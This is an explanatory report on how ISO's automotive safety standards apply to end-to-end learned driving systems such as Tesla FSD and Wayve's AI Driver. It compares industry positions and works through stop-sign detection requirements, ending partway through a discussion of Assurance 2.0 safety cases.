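# End-to-end learned driving systems and the ISO automotive safety standards

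## What the ISO standards require and what end-to-end driving changes

ISO's safety standards for road vehicles assume that engineers can divide a system into parts, write requirements for each part and test it against them. Some companies now train much or all of a driving system, from camera images to steering, as a single unit. Can the standards cover such systems, and what evidence would that take?

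The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its subcommittee on the electrical and electronic side of road vehicles prepared the three relevant documents. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but doesn't do its job well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence.

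The driving systems discussed here are Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), from version 12 on, and the AI Driver from Wayve, a London company that licenses its technology to carmakers. Both companies describe their products as *end-to-end*, meaning that developers train the system as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands.

### One stop sign under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers start work on a danger, such as an automated car failing to stop at a stop sign, long before anyone writes code. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out the order. Engineers first define the *item*, the system under study and its limits. They then analyse its hazards, rate the risks and set safety goals. Finally, they write a functional safety concept that turns the goals into requirements.

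A hazard in this standard always comes from malfunctioning behaviour. In the definitions given in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a *hazardous event* is a hazard combined with an operational situation, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. An entry in the analysis would therefore be something like "car enters the junction without stopping while cross traffic is passing", rather than "missed sign".

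Engineers rate that event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, up to E4, reflects how often the car is in the situation. Controllability, up to C3, reflects how hard it is for the driver or someone else to avert the harm. Together they give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the safety work must be. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the standard's table to a sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management (QM).

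Missing a stop sign can cause a fatal side-on collision, so severity is S3. Cars in many cities meet stop signs on most trips, so E4 is a reasonable guess for exposure. If nobody is watching the road, controllability is C3, the sum is 10 and the result is ASIL D. If a driver is supervising, and we assume that most such drivers would brake in time, controllability improves to C2 and the rating drops to ASIL C. These ratings are only an illustration, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own with traffic and accident data.

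Published examples follow the same logic. *SaSeVAL* (2021) assigns S3, E3 and C3, hence ASIL C, to an automated car that neither warns its driver of road works nor hands back control. C3 is the worst controllability rating, and it applies because the driver is not supposed to be monitoring the road. *On the Application of ISO 26262* expects C3 generally from automation level 3 upward, the level at which the system takes over monitoring the road. The scale fits such cases awkwardly because it presupposes a person who might step in, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* identifies controllability as a potential problem for vehicles with no crew.

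Each hazardous event that is assigned an ASIL also gets a safety goal. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes safety goals as the top-level requirements from which all the others derive. Here the goal might be that the car shall not pass a stop sign without first coming to a halt, with a rating of ASIL D. Engineers then divide the goal into requirements that the car detect the sign early enough, the planning software command a stop, and the brakes carry it out. They refine each of these into technical requirements and finally into requirements on software units, the smallest pieces of a program that can be tested alone. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL, unless engineers split it between sufficiently independent elements.

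Testing then moves back up through the levels, which is why engineers draw the process as a V. Under ISO 26262, evidence about the finished car is not enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, stress that the standard explicitly requires evidence at the level of software components: a specification of software safety requirements, verification of each unit, verification of the integrated software, and tests of the software embedded in its hardware. Developers must also document each step from safety goal to test case, according to itemis, a vendor of engineering tools. An assessor should be able to trace any test report back to the safety goal behind it.

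All this depends on dividing the system into parts with clear boundaries. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines an architecture as a representation that lets people identify building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces, and that allocates requirements to those blocks. It also defines a component as something logically or technically separable. Both definitions are easy to apply to a brake controller.

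### When nothing is broken

Now suppose a branch half hides the stop sign and the sun is low behind it. The car drives through without stopping, even though the camera and processor work and the software runs as its developers intended.

ISO 26262 offers little help here. It assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make a system deviate from that function, according to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults, and its introduction identifies machine learning as an area where these hazards are particularly relevant.

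The central term is *functional insufficiency*, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developers' description of the driving task, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. Either can go unnoticed for years until a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance on the road, leads to hazardous behaviour. The branch and the low sun are triggering conditions. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be supervising the system.

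ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises them. The stop-sign cases in this table are illustrative examples.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a clean sign in daylight | Area 2: low sun, which the developers know blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd sign nobody thought of, which the car handles anyway | Area 3: an odd sign nobody thought of, which the car ignores |

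The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. For area 2, developers can improve the system or restrict it, for instance by shrinking its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list what is in it. Developers have to search for hazards through simulation, long test drives and monitoring of cars already sold, and whatever they find moves to area 2.

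Developers also need to know when to stop looking. ISO 21448 calls for an *acceptance criterion*, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk. One of ISO's examples is a rate of one accident per X kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. A *validation target* makes the criterion testable, for example by requiring no hazardous behaviour in a Y-hour endurance run. X and Y are ISO's placeholders, and developers must choose and justify the values.

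ISO 21448 also assumes that the system can be divided into parts, though it relies on this less than ISO 26262 does. It uses a sense-plan-act model of the vehicle and has separate clauses on verifying the sensing, the planning algorithm and the actuation, followed by one on the integrated system. But it defines functional insufficiencies at the vehicle level as well as the element level. An engineer can therefore ask which circumstances make the car run stop signs without knowing which part is at fault, although fixing the problem may be harder without that knowledge.

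### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, came out in December 2024. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. The guidance is not limited to specific AI methods or vehicle functions, and it applies both when AI performs the function itself and when it serves as a safety mechanism for something else. An end-to-end driver therefore appears to be in scope. According to ISO's catalogue page, however, the document focuses mainly on machine learning and covers its established principles without going into the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

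The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle do the hazard analysis under other standards, not ISO/PAS 8800. They decide how dangerous a missed stop sign is and give the AI team a requirement. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through an example. In the vehicle-level analysis, engineers set a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They then use that limit, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive how reliably a sign detector must find a stop sign in each frame.

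The AI team refines the requirement further and must trace each refined requirement to a higher-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. If the AI system does not meet a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, the team must report that to the engineers of the surrounding system so that they can compensate. Hawkins also lists a duty to analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements, which leaves some leeway for a network with few recognisable elements.

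According to ISO, uses of AI vary too widely, and the state of the art changes too quickly, for the document to set detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptably low level. Each project must therefore build its own *assurance argument*, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI elements are safe enough for their use. Most of the document provides material for that argument, with clauses on deriving requirements, managing datasets, testing, safety analysis, and monitoring and retraining after release. One annex covers identifying software units within neural networks.

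Conformity therefore depends on whether an assessor finds an argument convincing, and two competent assessors might disagree. For a brake controller that must meet ASIL D, by contrast, an assessor can check the developer's work against requirements and methods that ISO has graded by ASIL.

PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification. ISO publishes one when industry needs guidance sooner than a full International Standard could be completed, and it requires a narrower consensus of experts. A PAS has a limited life, after which ISO either converts it into a standard or withdraws it. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, for example, replaced a 2019 PAS. ISO marked the concept-phase part of ISO 26262 for revision in July 2024, ISO 21448 in October 2025, and ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 February 2026, though the entry for ISO/PAS 8800 also lists two preliminary revision projects as abandoned.

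All three ISO standards are voluntary unless a regulator, a statute or a contract makes them binding. For example, a carmaker can require a software supplier by contract to follow ISO 26262, but a company that develops the software for its own cars has no such contract.

### Modular, modular end-to-end and monolithic

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the term "end-to-end" overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It first described networks that turned camera images directly into steering, but developers now apply it to systems with many maps, object representations and safety filters. For the standards, the most important feature of such a system is what passes between the part that perceives and the part that plans.

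In a *modular* system, such as the car in Hawkins's example, people decide what information passes between components. The car's perception software cleans up the camera image, draws a box around each object, labels the contents of the box and updates a database of objects, which separate decision software reads. An engineer can open that database and check whether the stop sign is there and in the right place. But the decision software never receives the information that the perception software discarded. Guan and colleagues add that developers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

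In a *modular end-to-end* system, perception and planning are still separate networks, but developers train them together. The perception network may pass the planner objects and maps that people can read, learned features (long lists of numbers that got their meaning in training), or both. When the planned path is wrong, the training procedure calculates how much each adjustable number in the system contributed to the error, a quantity called a gradient, and corrects those numbers, including the ones in the perception network. UniAD, an influential research system, combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in a design centered on the planning objective.

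In a *monolithic* end-to-end system, no human-defined interface separates perception from planning. PilotNet, the modern reference point for this design, was trained on recordings of human drivers to turn camera images into steering. No layer inside such a network is designed to represent a specific object, such as a stop sign. Developers can add an output that displays what the network appears to have detected, but the display does not prove that the car's path depends on that detection.

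### What Tesla and Wayve have disclosed

According to the version 12 release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code in its city-streets software with "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". The announcement covered only city streets. Highway driving moved to an end-to-end network at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

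Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has since explained why Tesla moved away from an explicit, modular approach. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that Tesla used to favour that approach because it was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". In an October 2025 post, reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he also called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". In the same post, which Teslarati quotes, he wrote that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". This rules out a traditional modular design, but FSD could still be either monolithic or modular end-to-end, because gradients flow the whole way in both.

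Tesla has been clearer about sensors. FSD uses cameras and no radar, lidar or high-definition maps, according to the listing for Elluswamy's June 2026 keynote, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). According to the same listing, he stated in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin ran with no safety driver. Removing the safety driver greatly changes the hazard analysis, because that person's supervision might have justified a C2 controllability rating.

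According to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall built Wayve on the conviction that one large neural network would beat modular, hand-coded systems. Understanding AI describes Wayve's system as a single foundation model that handles the entire driving task and uses the same transformer design as chatbots. Unlike Tesla, Wayve designs its system for many kinds of sensors and chips so that it can license the technology to almost any carmaker.

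The fullest recent account of Wayve is Shirouzu's July 2026 report for Reuters. It says that Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation as it unfolds and identifies safe paths through it. The map is at least one output that people can interpret, though it is unclear from the report whether the planner relies on the map or the engine merely produces it alongside the path. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argued that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Nissan, which plans to put the system in a van by March 2028, called it the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into".

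Public statements therefore place both systems toward the end-to-end side of the spectrum, but not at an exact point. Elon Musk's demonstration drive with version 12, before its release, shows what the shift means for a safety engineer. Version 11 had explicit control code for things like roundabouts, and Musk said that version 12 had basically none. At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. According to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Elluswamy said that only 0.5 percent of human drivers stop fully, and Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs at regulators' insistence.

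An engineer can tie the requirement to stop to particular lines of explicit control code and test those lines. When a network had learned from human driving, its developers' remedy was more training. The requirement is then tied to the training data and the behaviour of the whole car, and an assessor cannot easily identify any part in between that implements it.

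## Three positions on whether the standards can cope

Engineers and companies disagree about what would make an end-to-end driving system safe enough to satisfy the standards. Some want the system to include human-defined parts. Others would argue that the system is safe based on how the whole car behaves, whatever software it runs. A few companies let a neural network drive and use a separate system to check it.

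Most of the companies involved have a commercial interest in the debate. Mobileye, Bosch, NVIDIA and Wayve sell competing driving technology to carmakers, GM and Tesla develop it for their own cars, and Waymo runs robotaxis. Some companies with different approaches also have financial ties. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have built a car that runs a conventional safety system alongside the network. Wayve's chief executive dislikes this kind of design, but Shirouzu lists both companies among Wayve's investors.

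### Keep human-defined parts inside the system

In September 2023, soon after Musk's demonstration drive, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, then Mobileye's chief technology officer and chief executive, argued against end-to-end driving in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023). They judged the approach on transparency, controllability and performance.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate transparency with a residential road lined with parked cars. A child might run out, so driving slowly is safer, but a car that drives too slowly is less useful and holds up everyone else. Someone has to choose the speed, and they think society should have a say through regulation. They find it hard to see how regulators could dictate an end-to-end system's exact behaviour in all situations. With explicit planning software, an engineer can at least show a regulator where the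 software makes this trade-off and change it.

Controllability means that developers can fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the car worse overall. If a modular car misses half-hidden stop signs, engineers can retrain the sign detector and test it again. If they retrain a single network on more stop signs, its behaviour at roundabouts might change too, because the same adjustable numbers affect both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gave the language model GPT-4 as an example, writing that its performance had deteriorated as its developers kept trying to improve it.

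In their essay, performance means a very long *mean time between failures* (MTBF). They thought end-to-end learning might reach an MTBF of a few hours, which is orders of magnitude too short, and that each further tenfold improvement would be harder than the last. They estimated the MTBF of Musk's drive at roughly one hour, presumably counting it as a failure when the driver had to take over. Mobileye followed up with a calculation in 2024.

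The evidence on performance is now dated, since it came from a pre-release version of FSD 12 and the language models of 2023. The point about controllability has held up better because it doesn't depend on how well the network drives on average. A developer who retrains a network that drives excellently still has to show that the update broke nothing, and has to retest the whole car to do so because the network has no parts that can be tested separately.

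Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, gathered similar worries from engineers in autumn 2025. Mauricio Muñoz, a senior research engineer at AI Sweden, said that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible", because it is hard to tell which parts of the training data caused it. He also expects more faults in the first place, because a network that learns the whole task can pick up shortcuts, patterns that happen to work in the training data, and is harder to inspect than a component with one small job. The difficulty of locating faults is awkward under ISO 26262, where an engineer is supposed to trace a failed test back to a requirement on a particular unit.

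Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, called end-to-end learning "seductive" for companies but "dangerous for safety". He said it takes much less work to get the first 90 percent of a robotaxi operation going, and companies spend less on people to label objects and programmers to connect the modules. He wants a layer in the middle where people can "wiretap" what the system is doing. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, expects such cars to do well in near-normal conditions and fail when conditions stop matching past patterns. She suspected that end-to-end learning explained videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic, but she didn't know whether Waymo had deployed it.

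Some in this camp don't object to training a system as a whole. Mathias Pillin, the technology chief of Bosch Mobility, told a conference in Vienna that cars need "a structured architecture in the middle". Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion (combining data from different sensors) and planning, but can still train them end to end, with the interfaces between them adapting during training. This may improve the driving, but the interfaces may no longer mean what their designers intended. By Yoshida's account, when an audience member asked how interpretable this approach was, Pillin either had no good answer or misunderstood the question.

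GM also wants to keep the learned system but restore some structure. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a design in which a shared network turns sensor data into learned features, and perception decoders turn those features into maps and object tracks that people can read. The path generator receives both the features and the decoded objects. Guardrails then make the path obey physics, stay within drivable space and keep safety margins.

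Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, argues that guardrails around an opaque network would not be enough, because engineers would still struggle to interpret and validate its decisions. He says readable outputs let them test components and see more clearly what caused an error. He gives no test results to support this, and the path generator might still rely mostly on the features that nobody can read.

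### Argue from how the whole car behaves

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, also use the example of a street of parked cars but draw a different lesson. They work at TU Braunschweig, a German university, and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker Infineon. They think researchers and standards bodies separate "AI-related" problems too strictly from other problems. Much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers can't foresee everything a car will meet, whether they write rules or train a network.

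In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked vehicles. The engineers first describe the hazardous behaviour as the car following its lane too fast to slow down in time. From this they derive the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users. Neither step refers to software, so the goal applies whether the cause is a broken circuit, a weak sensor, a neural network's error or a gap in the specification.

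Next, the SOTIF analysis shows that the car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do and that its specification omits hidden areas. A pedestrian in such an area is the triggering condition. The engineers therefore add hidden areas to the specification and require the car to respond to people who may be in them. The car's internal design matters only after this step. If machine-learning models handle perception and decisions, the requirement becomes a data requirement, for instance that the training set must contain labelled hidden areas.

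This answers part of Mobileye's complaint about transparency, because a regulator could set a maximum speed for passing parked cars and measure it on a test track without looking inside the software. Linking the safety goal to the network is harder. Nolte and colleagues say that ISO/PAS 8800 requires that link but offers no specific method for making it, and they present their own approach as a starting point. They add that researchers are still working out how to measure the safety of a whole automated car, and they accept that the black-box character of AI models makes their structure harder to assure. Their data requirement also fits some systems better than others, since a network that learns mainly from recordings of driving may have no labels for hidden areas or anything else.

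Wayve's public argument also focuses on behaviour. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that developers can't just add data and hope errors go away. He wants an end-to-end architecture that is also "functionally safe", with a "robust behavioral safety case". He thinks engineers now have good tools for understanding how deep learning systems reason, but he calls it naive to expect to trace an outcome in a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code.

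Silvius Rus, Wayve's vice president of software, explained the objection to rules in Arm's podcast *The Future of Autonomous Driving*. Each rule is easy to understand, he said, but developers keep adding more to handle exceptions until they have "a house of cards". Wayve removed structure to give its single large model more room to learn. Rus suggested proving such models "like we prove humans". The model doesn't learn while driving, and Wayve validates a fixed version before putting it on the road, so an assessor at least has something stable to examine.

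The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. A driving examiner can pass someone after a short test partly because people generalise from experience in similar ways. A learner who stops at every clear stop sign will almost certainly recognise one with a branch across it. Nobody has equally good grounds for assuming that about a network, so it would need a much longer test with more unusual cases.

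Wayve's hiring suggests that it isn't trying to avoid the standards. A Wayve job advertised on Jobera requires at least five years' experience of applying ISO 26262 and includes building a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. The company has also developed a framework for testing datasets, which the University of Warwick announced in *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the university, told Shirouzu that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other".

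In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an outside engineer, describes a ride through German towns in a Wayve test car that left him cautiously optimistic. On one narrow old-town street, the car slowed early for an oncoming van and made a tight left turn without touching the kerb. But he expects end-to-end systems to face their hardest questions over ISO 26262, safety cases and United Nations vehicle regulations. The visit was too short to discuss in depth how to build a safety case for an opaque model.

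Tesla doesn't appear to have stated publicly whether FSD conforms to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. It may follow them internally without saying so, since a carmaker that writes its own software has little need to advertise conformity. According to Briefly's *Tesla says Europe could finally get FSD in 2026*, Tesla sought European approval by showing compliance with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, and applying for exemptions from other rules.

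The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it compared data from European test cars running FSD Supervised with data from recent Teslas without it, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. This is evidence about the system's behaviour, and RDW, an outside body, collected some of it. But the driver must stay in control when using FSD Supervised, so the evidence can't settle whether FSD is safe without a driver.

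Tesla's own statistics are less persuasive. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that the company gave Dutch and Swedish regulators figures behind its claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing. Musk has gone further, promising that version 15 will "far exceed human levels of safety" even without supervision (The Next Web, 2026).

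### Let the network drive and check it separately

Some companies combine an opaque learned system with a hand-coded one. The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs DRIVE AV, software from the chip company NVIDIA that contains two driving systems, or stacks. NVIDIA says an end-to-end stack does the core driving, while a classical stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails. The redundancy extends to sensing, planning and execution, according to another NVIDIA post.

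RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) adds that the car picks whichever path is safest and most comfortable. Sarah Tariq, NVIDIA's vice president of autonomous driving software, said this is usually the network's path.

The design suits ISO 26262 well, at least in theory. If the two stacks are independent enough, engineers can use *ASIL decomposition* to split a requirement between them so that each may carry a lower ASIL. A carmaker could assign the most demanding requirements to the classical stack, which it can specify, trace and test in the usual way, and less demanding ones to the network. It would also get the network's smoother driving without first explaining how the network works.

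NVIDIA has published more than most companies about how its work relates to the standards. The table combines information from the company's general safety report and *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a technical brief by Topan, Anand and colleagues.

| Standard | What NVIDIA says it does | What outside assessors examined |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Detects failures, then returns control to the driver at Level 2 or keeps operating until the car reaches a safe state at Levels 3 and 4 | TÜV SÜD certified the operating system and core development processes to ASIL D. TÜV Rheinland assessed safety planning for a Level 4 system |
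| ISO 21448 | Aims to make performance failures, such as missing a pedestrian, sufficiently rare | The same TÜV Rheinland assessment covered SOTIF planning |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Contributes to its development; the safety report still lists it as unfinished | The same assessment covered planning for AI safety |

The ISO certificates in the safety report cover the operating system, the chips and boards, and the development processes, but not the network that drives the CLA. TÜV Rheinland did assess DRIVE AV itself, but against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Its Level 4 assessment covered management plans and the strategy for verification and validation, which are necessary but can't show that the finished car is safe.

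The sample requirements from Topan and colleagues cover both driving behaviour and perception, so NVIDIA evidently sees no need to choose between them. One limits a supervised car to one serious traffic conflict at unprotected intersections per 20,000 hours, which testers could check from behaviour alone. Another allows a Level 4 car one camera error about obstacles during lane changes per 10,000 hours. To check that, engineers need a perception output to compare with what was really there.

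Waymo does not either. It told Yoshida that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety and performance at scale, and told Shirouzu much the same in 2026. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that developers can train end to end because gradients pass through all its components. The components exchange learned features, but the model also produces readable objects, their attributes and road layouts. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies the paths the model proposes. Waymo therefore combines an internal structure like GM's with an outside check like NVIDIA's.

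It also has the strongest record. Waymo reports well over 100 million fully autonomous miles and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Those totals can't show how much the validation layer contributed, and Koopman doubts that safety data carries over when a company changes its architecture.

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that systems combining rules with learning often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. If Wayve is right that hand-written safety logic turns brittle in unusual situations, the classical stack will be least reliable when the network most needs checking. The classical stack may also not be independent of the network, since RoboHorizon reports that the CLA's whole system runs on one chip.

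### Where the positions part

For the half-hidden stop sign, GM's engineers would want a requirement on the part that detects signs, like the per-frame detection rate in Hawkins's example. On Wayve's view, a limit on how often the car runs stop signs could be enough, and the developers would decide how the network meets it. NVIDIA's classical stack can catch a missed sign only if it finds the sign itself, so this checker still needs a requirement on sign detection.

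A car might show the sign on its display and still drive through. Bosch, GM and Waymo all build structure into their systems that engineers can read, but it helps explain such a mistake only if the planner uses it. Kendall is content with tools that give useful insight into a network, even if they can't trace each decision to one cause. Koopman considers machine learning uninterpretable without some way to read what happens between input and output, and in 2025 no company had published details of how it would provide one.

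The less an assessor can learn from a system's parts, the more evidence has to come from road tests and simulations. Wayve's approach therefore relies most on testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think statistical methods struggle with rare situations, whereas Topan and colleagues believe simulation, road tests and data from customers' cars can together supply the evidence. A separate checker could reduce the evidence needed for the network itself, provided the two seldom fail at the same time.

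## Whether a learned driver can be divided and inspected

A system is easiest to assess when its parts have their own requirements and test results. The sign detector in Hawkins's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 is such a part, and the developers of an end-to-end driver would have to find a substitute for requirements like those it has.

### What the stop-sign figures depend on

Hawkins requires the detector to find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of frames where the sign is within 80 metres, and to place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The detector may report a stop sign in no more than about 1 percent of frames that don't contain one.

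These figures are tolerable only because separate decision software collects detections over several frames before it acts, and the system's architect decides how many frames it needs. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 80 metres in just under six seconds. If its camera takes 30 frames a second, the sign appears in about 170 frames, and the detector may miss it in eight or nine of them. On a road with no stop signs, the detector could report one every three seconds or so, and a car that braked each time would be undriveable.

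The distances depend on the rest of the car too. Engineers get the 80 metres from assumptions about the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. The 1.2 metres matters because the decision software has to match each sign to the road it applies to. If the detector misplaces a sign for cars leaving the motorway, a car staying on it might brake abruptly.

A detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because successive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show the same sign behind the same branch in the same light. The chance of missing several frames in a row therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the error rates for single frames. For a detector that misses 5 percent of frames, multiplying would put the chance of ten misses in a row at 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion, but that would be correct only if the misses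 were independent.

At the extreme, a detector could find 19 stop signs out of 20 in every frame and the twentieth in none. If each sign stays in view for equally long, this detector meets the 95 percent requirement, yet the car misses one stop sign in 20. So the success rate per frame doesn't establish how often the car will miss a sign. Engineers also need a requirement for each approach to a sign, such as a limit on how often the detector fails to find the sign in enough frames before the car must brake. For the same reason, a hundred test images of one sign provide much less evidence than images of a hundred signs.

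An end-to-end network receives the same 170 frames and produces a path, with no detector output in between. The 95 percent and 1.2 metre figures therefore no longer apply, and there is no separate decision software whose frame count an architect could set. The limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles still applies, but developers would have to turn it into requirements on the car's behaviour: where it must stop, how late it may start to brake and how often it may stop unnecessarily.

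They would also have to specify the conditions. Hawkins's simplified list also works well for end-to-end systems. It covers rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged, which gives up to 1,728 combinations. The developer of a detector can fill gaps in the data with edited images, as Hawkins does for fog, glare and rain. An end-to-end developer needs whole approaches to a junction, simulated or driven. Each approach takes more work to produce than an image, but it shows the outcome of the whole approach directly, so nobody has to guess how errors in individual frames combine.

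Compensating for a weakness is also harder. In Hawkins's car, the engineers of the surrounding system could make the decision software more cautious in fog. If the network does all the driving, they can restrict where and when it drives, or add a separate checker, but they can adjust little else.

### Looking for units inside the network

Safety researchers worried about this long before Tesla released version 12. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how machine learning fits the standard's 2011 edition. They recommend in the body of the paper that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning. Their conclusion is stricter, recommending that the standard allow machine learning only at the level of components, which amounts to a ban on end-to-end learning.

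Their main reason was that the parts of a trained network aren't stable. An engineer might find a group of artificial neurons that responds to stop signs, but that group emerged in training rather than by design, and retraining on slightly different data could move it or break it up. An assessor can't rely on test results for a unit that may not exist after the next update.

Salay and colleagues also checked the software techniques that the standard lists for individual units and found that about 40 percent did not apply to machine learning at all. One is a rule against using a variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning in a trained model. This count assumes that people programmed the architecture and that only the units were learned. It therefore applies to a learned unit like Hawkins's detector, and an end-to-end driver has further problems.

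They did not think conventional programming could solve everything, either. Nobody can completely specify how to recognise a pedestrian, though an engineer can write a partial specification, such as requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall. A modular car with learned perception is already hard to fit within ISO 26262, and end-to-end training makes it harder.

ISO did not adopt a ban in ISO/PAS 8800, but two of its annexes deal with the problems Salay and colleagues raised. In the published edition, Annex C is a seven-page analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. ISO's August 2024 draft divided Annex C into guidance on Part 4 of ISO 26262, which covers system development, and Part 6, which covers software development. Annex F devotes three pages to identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer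 guidance but impose no requirements.

How much such guidance can help depends on the network. In a modular end-to-end system, the perception network is the obvious candidate for a unit, because engineers can write requirements for its readable outputs and test them. If the planner also receives learned features, however, those tests cover only part of its input. Each round of joint training also changes the perception network, so engineers have to repeat the tests. They could freeze the perception network once it has passed and train only the planner, but they would lose the main benefit of joint training, which is that errors in planning improve perception. Engineers can also split a monolithic network after any layer, but they have no requirements for what that layer should output.

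ISO/PAS 8800 may not force developers to divide a network into components. According to Hawkins, they must test the integrated AI system and any components that can be tested alone. If a network has no such components, only the whole system is tested. But developers must also justify that the AI technology they chose can meet its safety requirements, so an assessor could still ask why they chose a single network.

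ISO 26262 also still applies to hardware faults and conventional software bugs. The code that loads the network and runs it on a chip consists of ordinary software units that engineers can specify and test. The difficulty is limited to what the network has learned, but in an end-to-end system that includes most of the driving.

### Dividing the work instead

If the network can't be divided into useful parts, engineers can instead divide the process that produced it. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, most of them at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve, tried this on Wayve's system in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). They used Assurance 2.0, a method of building safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence that also requires developers to record possible objections, called defeaters.

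The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues divide it into three phases (writing requirements, testing, and monitoring after release) and split those into 15 stages, such as planning tests or handling incidents. For each stage, they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and how the quality of each was measured. A complete case has at least 150 branches.

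The three portions shown of the case for Wayve's system cover the people who test it, the requirements phase and monitoring. The evidence about the testers consists of items like the test manager's résumé and a report confirming that the manager is suitably qualified. The evidence for the requirements phase includes a scoring report on the training and testing datasets. The evidence for monitoring is largely documented techniques and audit reports.

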